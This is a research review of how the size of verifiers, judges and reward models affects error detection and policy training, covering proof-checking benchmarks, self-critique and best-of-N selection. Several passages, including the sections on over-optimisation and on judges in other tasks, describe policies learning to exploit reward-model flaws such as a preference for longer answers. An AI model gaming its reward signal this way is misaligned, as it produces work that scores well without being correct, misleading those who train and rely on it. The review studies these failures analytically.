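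Verification helped weak to middling generators most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o narrowed the gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B from 10.3 to 2.5 percentage points, because the smaller model's errors were easier to remove.

These verifiers didn't reason at length, and doing so might have helped them. But TNR still fell as the generators got stronger for two Qwen3 models tested in their reasoning mode.

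### Checking frontier proofs step by step

Hard2Verify uses solutions written by stronger models to harder problems. Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from recent mathematical competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and collected 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were leading models in 2025. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking the solutions step by step. They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier error, even if the step itself was valid. A verifier that misses one subtle error can therefore lose points on every later step that relies on it.

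The table gives the results for model series with several sizes. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM is a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution. The others are general language models.

| Series | Parameters | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 7 billion | 84.4 | 13.2 | 48.8 |
| | 14 billion | 88.3 | 32.6 | 60.4 |
| | 72 billion | 96.8 | 15.3 | 56.0 |
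| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 93.0 | 37.6 | 65.3 |
| | 14 billion | 94.2 | 36.8 | 65.5 |
| | 32 billion | 91.9 | 36.0 | 64.0 |
| | 235 billion | 97.4 | 47.7 | 72.6 |
| gpt-oss | 20 billion | 93.1 | 57.3 | 75.2 |
| | 120 billion | 94.5 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 7 billion | 87.1 | 28.0 | 57.6 |
| | 72 billion | 89.5 | 22.1 | 55.8 |

Size made little difference within most of these series. Going from 8 to 32 billion parameters didn't help Qwen3, though the 235B model did better. The choice of series mattered more. Qwen3 8B beat Qwen2.5 72B by 9 points, at least partly because the Qwen3 models reasoned at length before answering. GPT-5, whose size OpenAI hasn't published, did best, with a TPR of 94.4% and a TNR of 78.7%.

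The weak verifiers mostly failed by accepting errors. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general identity but proved it for only one value. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

The process reward models are the most relevant here because they were trained to score solutions. The 72B model's balanced accuracy was 1.7 points lower than the 7B model's on individual steps and 3.7 points higher on whole solutions, but that gain comes from very few cases. The published percentages fit a test of only 18 fully correct solutions and 82 flawed ones, presumably because Pandit and colleagues used the rest to set the models' thresholds. If the test was that small, the larger model accepted two more correct solutions than the smaller one and three more flawed ones.

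On a measure of finding the first error that combines TPR and TNR, the 72B model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. ProcessBench is an older test with solutions by weaker models to mostly easier problems, so the drop can't be attributed to stronger authors alone. Within Hard2Verify, errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models that wrote solutions, were the easiest to catch. Gemini 2.5 Pro's were the hardest, even though GPT-5 got more solutions fully correct.

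### Whether checking is easier than solving

Pandit and colleagues also had the three models that wrote the solutions check their own work. On nearly every problem, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. They took this as a hopeful sign that a verifier may not need to be as capable as the model it checks.

But a model can judge more steps correctly than it writes correctly and still miss most errors. If it accepts every step, the share it judges correctly equals the share it wrote correctly. To raise the first share above the second, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. If five of a solution's ten steps are wrong, and the model rejects one of those five and accepts the rest, it has written 50% of the steps correctly and judged 60% correctly, but missed four of the five errors.

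In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model's ability to spot flaws grows faster than its ability to produce flaws that are hard to spot. They trained five OpenAI models of increasing capability to summarise one aspect of a text and to point out flaws in such summaries. They measured scale by each model's prediction loss instead of its parameter count because the models had different pretraining.

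People found flaws in the best models' summaries about 20% less often than in the worst models', and the flaws that remained were harder to criticise. Even so, larger models more often wrote a helpful criticism of their own flawed summaries. At least on this task, then, models got better at spotting flaws faster than their own flaws got harder to spot.

That measure counts only flawed summaries, so it doesn't penalise a model for criticising a good one. In another of the study's tests, which is closer to how a reward model works, each model wrote two answers and picked the one it rated less likely to contain a flaw. The picked answers were better than average, and this advantage may have grown slightly with scale. The trends were less consistent on simpler tasks with checkable answers, such as addition and alphabetical sorting. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the improvement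 with scale was a fundamental trend.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that stronger models were less useful for checking their own solutions but more useful for checking those of other model families. A verifier also helped less the more its own solutions resembled the solver's. This makes sense, since a model that overlooks a case when solving a problem may well overlook it again when checking.

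*Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models checking answers to questions about medical images were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. The test used only answers known to be wrong, and the verifiers were not told which model had written them. The comparison accounted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were. How subtle an error is therefore depends partly on the pairing of the model that made it and the model checking it.

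### Small edits that break formal proofs

Formal proofs allow tighter control over the error. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) contains 250 pairs of one valid and one invalid proof, mostly from olympiad-style problems. The proofs are written in Lean 4, a programming language for mathematical proofs whose software checks every step, so the labels are almost certain to be right.

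The invalid proofs are of five types, with 50 pairs for each. The smallest edits change one thing in a valid proof, such as replacing a variable or using the wrong one of two similar assumptions. Others contain typical mistakes of proof-writing models, long and sophisticated but faulty arguments, or comments that defend a bad step. In the last type, Python code replaces the Lean proof.

When a model compared the two proofs side by side, it had to choose correctly in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The table compares language models of different sizes from the same series, all acting as judges.

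| Series | Smaller model | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CompassJudger | 30.8% (7 billion) | 35.2% (14 billion) |
| Skywork-Critic | 22.0% (8 billion) | 25.6% (70 billion) |
| Gödel-Prover-V2 | 0.4% (8 billion) | 24.4% (32 billion) |

The gains in the first two series are small enough to be due to chance. The models in the third series were trained to write Lean proofs, and even the larger one did no better than random guessing. Training a model to produce valid proofs evidently doesn't teach it to recognise invalid ones. Ulusan and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than scale, because Con-J-Qwen2, a judge with 7 billion parameters, scored 42.8% and beat most of the models with 70 billion or more. Selene-1-70B scored slightly higher, at 44.4%, and Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 59.8%.

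On the smallest edits, Opus 4.5 scored 46%, the 70B and 72B judges scored between 22% and 44%, and a 7B judge scored 16%. With 50 pairs, each score has a standard error of five to seven points, so these results are at most weak evidence that size helps.

For most judges, small edits weren't the hardest errors to detect. CompassJudger-14B scored 28% on them but only 2% on the long faulty proofs. A score of 2% is well below chance and suggests that it preferred the more elaborate proof. However, only the small-edit pairs keep the rest of the proof the same. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the long faulty proofs from scratch while another model wrote the valid ones, so differences in writing style may have affected the scores, including Opus 4.5's own.

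### Results for newer models

Some newer verifiers reject too many valid proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting and Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much weaker model, on university-level and harder proofs. GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones, nearly always because it was too strict. Intern-S2 accepted 251 invalid proofs but rejected only 17 valid ones. Comparing only their total mistakes, 207 and 268, would miss this difference in the kinds of mistakes they made.

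*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found a similar weakness in smaller models. They missed flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than frontier models did, while the two groups differed by only 1.1 points in how often they rejected valid ones. But much of this gap may come from the prompts given to the small models. With 12 different prompts, gpt-oss-120b found all but 3 of 140 reasoning errors in at least one attempt. That result doesn't count false alarms, which tend to increase when a model makes 12 attempts.

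Nie and colleagues dealt with false alarms with a two-stage method. A language model first searches a solution for possible errors, both as a whole and in parts. The same model then judges whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. They compared this method with a simple vote over 16 judgments, allowing each method to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected.

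| Test | Vote | Two stages | Two stages, with training for the second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Putnam competition problems | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Research problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The researchers chose each threshold on the test data, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. Still, gains of 15 to 32 points without a change in model size suggest that a verifier often misses an error because it doesn't check the right step. Once someone points to the suspicious step, the same model can often judge it correctly.

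Even the strongest models of autumn 2026 miss some errors. Using frontier models, Nie and colleagues found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints they checked. OpenAI's internal models had overlooked these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, but the main results held after correction. The method also found an error in a separate paper on the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. Human reviewers had missed that error, as had 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro.

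### How far this carries over to reward models

A verifier's tendency to accept too many answers matters less in a reward model that ranks them, because raising every score equally does not change their order. A scalar score also keeps small differences that a yes-or-no verdict loses, so a model that accepts both answers in a pair might still score the correct one higher. Balanced accuracy can therefore underestimate how well the same model would rank pairs.

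Trained reward models may instead reject too many correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, reports that general language models tend to accept too many answers. But in one test, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers while rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. A reward model's balance between these two errors depends largely on its acceptance threshold.

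The wrong answers in that test were made by deliberately corrupting other answers. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that results on such errors can mislead, because a verifier may catch random mistakes but miss the ones a particular generator tends to make. On this view, a developer should test a reward model on mistakes made by the policy it will score. A good result on GPT-4o's mistakes in RM-Bench may overstate how well a reward model will catch a stronger policy's mistakes.

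The effect of the author's strength probably carries over to reward models, since they have to find the same flaws in the same text. But the evidence is indirect, because Zhou and colleagues didn't test scalar reward models, and Pandit and colleagues didn't break down their process reward models' results by author. If the effect is as large as it was for Qwen2.5-72B, a developer who makes the policy and the reward model larger together could see little or no improvement in how many errors the reward model catches.

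## What happens when larger reward models are put to use

A fixed test measures how often a reward model ranks existing answers correctly. Developers care more about the quality of the answers the reward model selects, or of those a policy learns to write from its scores. Test accuracy is related to this quality, but a reward model that does better on a test doesn't always train a better policy.

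### How well test scores predict results

Liu and colleagues tested whether reward models' RM-Bench scores correlate with the performance of policies trained with them, using the four scalar Tulu 2.5 reward models that they also compared with DPO models. The correlation between RM-Bench scores and the policies' results in mathematics, code and safety was 0.55 (p = 0.07).

That is weak evidence. The p-value is consistent with treating 12 data points as independent, one for each of the four reward models in each of the three areas. If only the four reward models count as independent, the same correlation has a p-value of 0.45. Liu and colleagues also used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code. They give a reason, but such choices make a chance correlation more likely. The older RewardBench had a correlation of only 0.21 with the same policies, though with so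 few models the difference could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues warn that the relationship may not hold for other base models or training methods.

Malik and colleagues took 16 answers per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3 SFT, and had each of 113 reward models pick the best one. The prompts came from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, code, factual questions and other tasks. The average accuracy of the selected answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores, and the Factuality subset predicted it best. This is encouraging because Factuality is also where size helped most consistently.

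But the correlation depends partly on including some very bad reward models. Malik and colleagues list both scores for 17 reward models. The correlation across these models is 0.92, but it drops to 0.66 without the three trained on flipped labels.

The high correlation applies to a fairly weak policy, whose mistakes are probably easier to catch than those of a strong one. Stronger policies were also tested, but they got so many of their 16 answers right that the reward models had little to choose between.

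### Where reinforcement learning gains level off

Malik and colleagues also used those 17 reward models, all with 8 billion parameters, to train the same policy by reinforcement learning. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table shows the range of scores in each group.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
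| Same model lineage and similar prompts to the policy's | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first group, the reward models' test scores spanned 19 points, but the policies trained with them differed by only 1.2 points. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6%, well below the top score. Once a reward model was moderately good, higher accuracy made no visible difference to the policy.

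In the last group, the reward model with the highest test score was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, but the policy it trained scored 54.5, barely better than before training. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 SFT share a base model, so even a difference in later training was enough to limit the policy's improvement. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. They also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, which might contribute to the gap, but they didn't establish the cause.

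Replacing a small reward model with a larger one from a different lineage could do more harm through the mismatch than good through the extra accuracy. The experiment doesn't test the effect of size itself, and its results come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show any later decline.

### How selection makes a rare error common

A test counts each mistake once, while best-of-N searches for the answer with the highest score, including one that scores highly by mistake. Suppose that 1% of a policy's answers contain some flaw that the reward model scores above every correct answer. If the flaw appears independently in each answer, the chance that best-of-N returns a flawed one is

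1 − (1 − 0.01)ᴺ

The last column below shows what happens if a larger reward model makes this mistake on only half as many answers.

| Answers sampled (N) | Flaw in 1% of answers | Flaw in 0.5% of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 7.7% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 27.4% |
| 256 | 92.4% | 72.3% |

On a test where 1% of pairs contain the flaw, halving the mistakes raises accuracy by half a percentage point, too little to notice on most benchmarks. When the reward model chooses among 16 sampled answers, the same improvement prevents a wrong answer on 7% of prompts, but with 256 samples even the better reward model usually returns a flawed answer.

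Few flaws raise an answer's score above that of every correct answer, so this is an extreme case. If scores otherwise follow a normal distribution and the flaw adds one standard deviation, best-of-16 returns a flawed answer about 4% of the time and best-of-256 about 10%. If the flaw has no effect on the score, the rate stays at 1% however many answers the policy generates. An error that the reward model misses is therefore much less dangerous than one that it rewards, for example because the flawed answer is also longer.

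Reinforcement learning can amplify a flaw further because the policy learns to produce it more often. With the usual penalty for drifting, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ)

where π₀ is the starting policy, r the reward model's score and λ the strength of the penalty. Malik and colleagues used λ = 0.05. In the Schrödinger's cat example, the longer wrong answer scored 0.18 points above the correct one. Training to the optimum would multiply its odds against the correct answer by exp(0.18 / 0.05), or about 37. If the policy originally wrote the correct answer 99 times for every time it wrote the wrong one, the wrong one's share would rise from 1% to 27%.

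The shorter wrong answer scored only 0.01 points below the correct one, so training would raise the odds of the correct answer over it by 22%. These figures depend on the scale of the reward model's scores, and real training rarely reaches the optimum. But they show how a gap that looks negligible on a test can change what a policy writes.

### Over-optimisation

When a policy trains too long against an imperfect reward model, its score can keep rising while the true quality of its answers falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes it as a recurring pattern in training runs, with results on other evaluations peaking and then declining as the reward climbs.

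Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how overoptimisation depends on the size of the reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model and checked the results with the gold model.

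They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from where it began. For best-of-N it is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.8 for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score for best-of-N followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets the initial gain and β the later loss. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Halving β while α stays the same therefore doubles the best achievable gain, and the peak comes at four times the KL divergence.

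In these experiments, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. With the training data held fixed, larger reward models gave higher gold scores and withstood more optimisation. Below about 2,000 preference pairs, size helped very little and every model stayed close to chance. Enlarging the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the amount of over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues separate two ways for a reward model to be wrong. If its score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of score brings an expected gain of

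Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

points of true quality. With equal variances, that is half a point. Such noise wastes effort but never makes harder optimisation harmful. For the gold score to fall, something else must go wrong, such as the policy reaching unusual answers on which the reward model's habits no longer work. Their example is a learned preference for longer answers. They attribute β mostly to this second kind of failure, so its decline with size suggests that larger reward models are more robust on unfamiliar answers.

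Test scores may have predicted the best-of-16 results so well because best-of-16 applies little optimisation. It doesn't change the answers the policy generates, and choosing one of 16 rarely finds the strange cases where a reward model fails badly.

This experiment doesn't penalize a small reward model for missing a subtle error, such as a wrong word, if the gold model misses it too. It measures how much size helps a reward model imitate the 6-billion-parameter gold model, and people might notice mistakes that both models miss.

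Policies can over-optimise even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning version of Gao and colleagues' formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length, which is consistent with RM-Bench, where larger reward models showed less style bias.

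### How much the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The formula comes from treating the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M draws lies about σ√(2 log 2M) above the average. This limits the gain from the data, because comparisons give no information about answers that don't appear in them. The gain from optimisation is limited to σ√(2K) by a separate argument. The lower of the two limits applies, so a developer with more preference data can optimise further before the data limits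 the gain.

To test the rule, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them. They used these models to select among N answers to each of 128 new prompts, with N as high as 8,192. The best gain over all values of N rose linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of labelled pairs, with an R² between 0.97 and 0.99 when the labels had no added noise. For the smallest reward model, a line in log M fits almost equally well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for √(log M)), so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that gains grow more slowly as M increases.

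The slowdown is severe, as using 500 times as much data, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √(log M) by only 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. Adding random errors that changed about a third of the labels left the same general shape.

The formula doesn't include model size, and the same shape fitted all three reward models. The theoretical limit would therefore apply to a reward model of any size if, as the theory assumes, everything known about the answers' quality came from the comparisons. That assumption leaves out what a reward model's base model learned in pretraining, so the theory allows gains from size only if they come from that knowledge.

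The experiment also increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, each with 300 pairs, so it doesn't separate the value of more comparisons from the value of more varied prompts.

### Judges from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) is the most direct recent test of how reward model size affects training. It trained policies to write short stories using judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All the models belong to the Qwen3 family.

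The researchers first trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the higher-voted story in each pair labelled as better. Its choices matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used it to relabel about 21,800 other pairs and trained two kinds of smaller judge on them. They used supervised learning to train answer-only judges to name the better story immediately, and reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right verdict, to train reasoning judges that wrote out their reasoning first.

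The researchers then used each judge to train policies by online DPO. The policy wrote two new stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the policy learned to make the winner more likely. The researchers dropped the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps they saved a set of the policy's stories, and the reference judge compared these sets to give each an Elo rating. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

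Larger answer-only judges trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the peak rating rose from 1488 with a 4B judge to 1549 with an 8B judge and 1719 with a 14B judge. The policy trained with the 14B judge would win about 79% of comparisons with the one trained with the 4B judge. Reasoning judges also improved with size overall, but the 8B reasoning judge did slightly better than the 14B one, at 1507 against 1451.

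Raychev and colleagues fitted a line to the average of each run's five best ratings. Doubling the size of an answer-only judge was associated with a gain of 136 points, and doubling the size of the policy with a gain of 176. For reasoning judges, the corresponding gains were 116 and 119. These estimates are rough because the fit uses only 16 runs for six coefficients, and they did not repeat any run with another random seed.

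### When the more accurate judge trains a worse policy

At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than answer-only judges on the fixed test. In training, the order usually reversed. Answer-only judges gave the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings:

| Policy | Judge | Lead of the answer-only judge at peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
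| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but the intervals reflect only uncertainty in the recorded comparisons, not how much the results might change in a second training run.

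Further training of a single judge produced a similar reversal. A 4B reasoning judge's test accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy when used for training.

These runs show over-optimisation. Between steps 320 and 460 of one run with a 4B reasoning judge, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972 while its rating by the reference fell from 803 to 501. Policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

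One possible reason is that the fixed test uses stories written by people, while in training the judge evaluates stories written by a policy that keeps changing. It also matters which pairs a judge gets wrong, because two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions. Raychev and colleagues also suggest that reasoning judges may have learned arguments that give the right verdict on familiar stories but fail on new ones. They didn't test any of these explanations.

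The result does not show that reasoning judges are worse in general. The two kinds of judge also learned in different ways. The reference judge is an answer-only model, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges. When the researchers had a different model, with 235 billion parameters, compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from answer-only training in 42 of them, close to an even split. The reference judge's preferences are also odd. In the setting where the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories at the answer-only peak began with the same line.

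The evidence that size helps is somewhat stronger, because it comes from comparing judges of the same kind trained on the same data. But this comparison relies on the same reference, and a 14B Qwen3 judge may just be better than a 4B one at imitating a 32B Qwen3 judge. Stories also have no correct answer, so none of these ratings measures whether larger judges catch more factual or logical mistakes.

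### Larger judges in other tasks

Two studies of other tasks found that increasing a judge's size helps less as the judge gets larger. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) used Qwen2.5 language models as judges in training a 7-billion-parameter model to reason about images. The trained model's average over three summary scores rose from 67.2% before training to 73.7% with a 7B judge, 77.7% with a 14B judge and 79.1% with a 32B judge. The researchers attribute the differences to the smaller judges' noisier rewards, which separate similar answers less well.

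*RANGER* (2026) used Mistral language models as judges to reward an agent that searches for information in a graph. Replacing a 24B judge with an 8B one lowered the agent's results substantially, to below an existing baseline, while a 128B judge improved them only marginally. The judges come from different model releases, so size isn't the only difference. Larger judges gave stricter rewards. The researchers suspect that small judges more often reward bad results, and that the agent can learn to exploit these errors.
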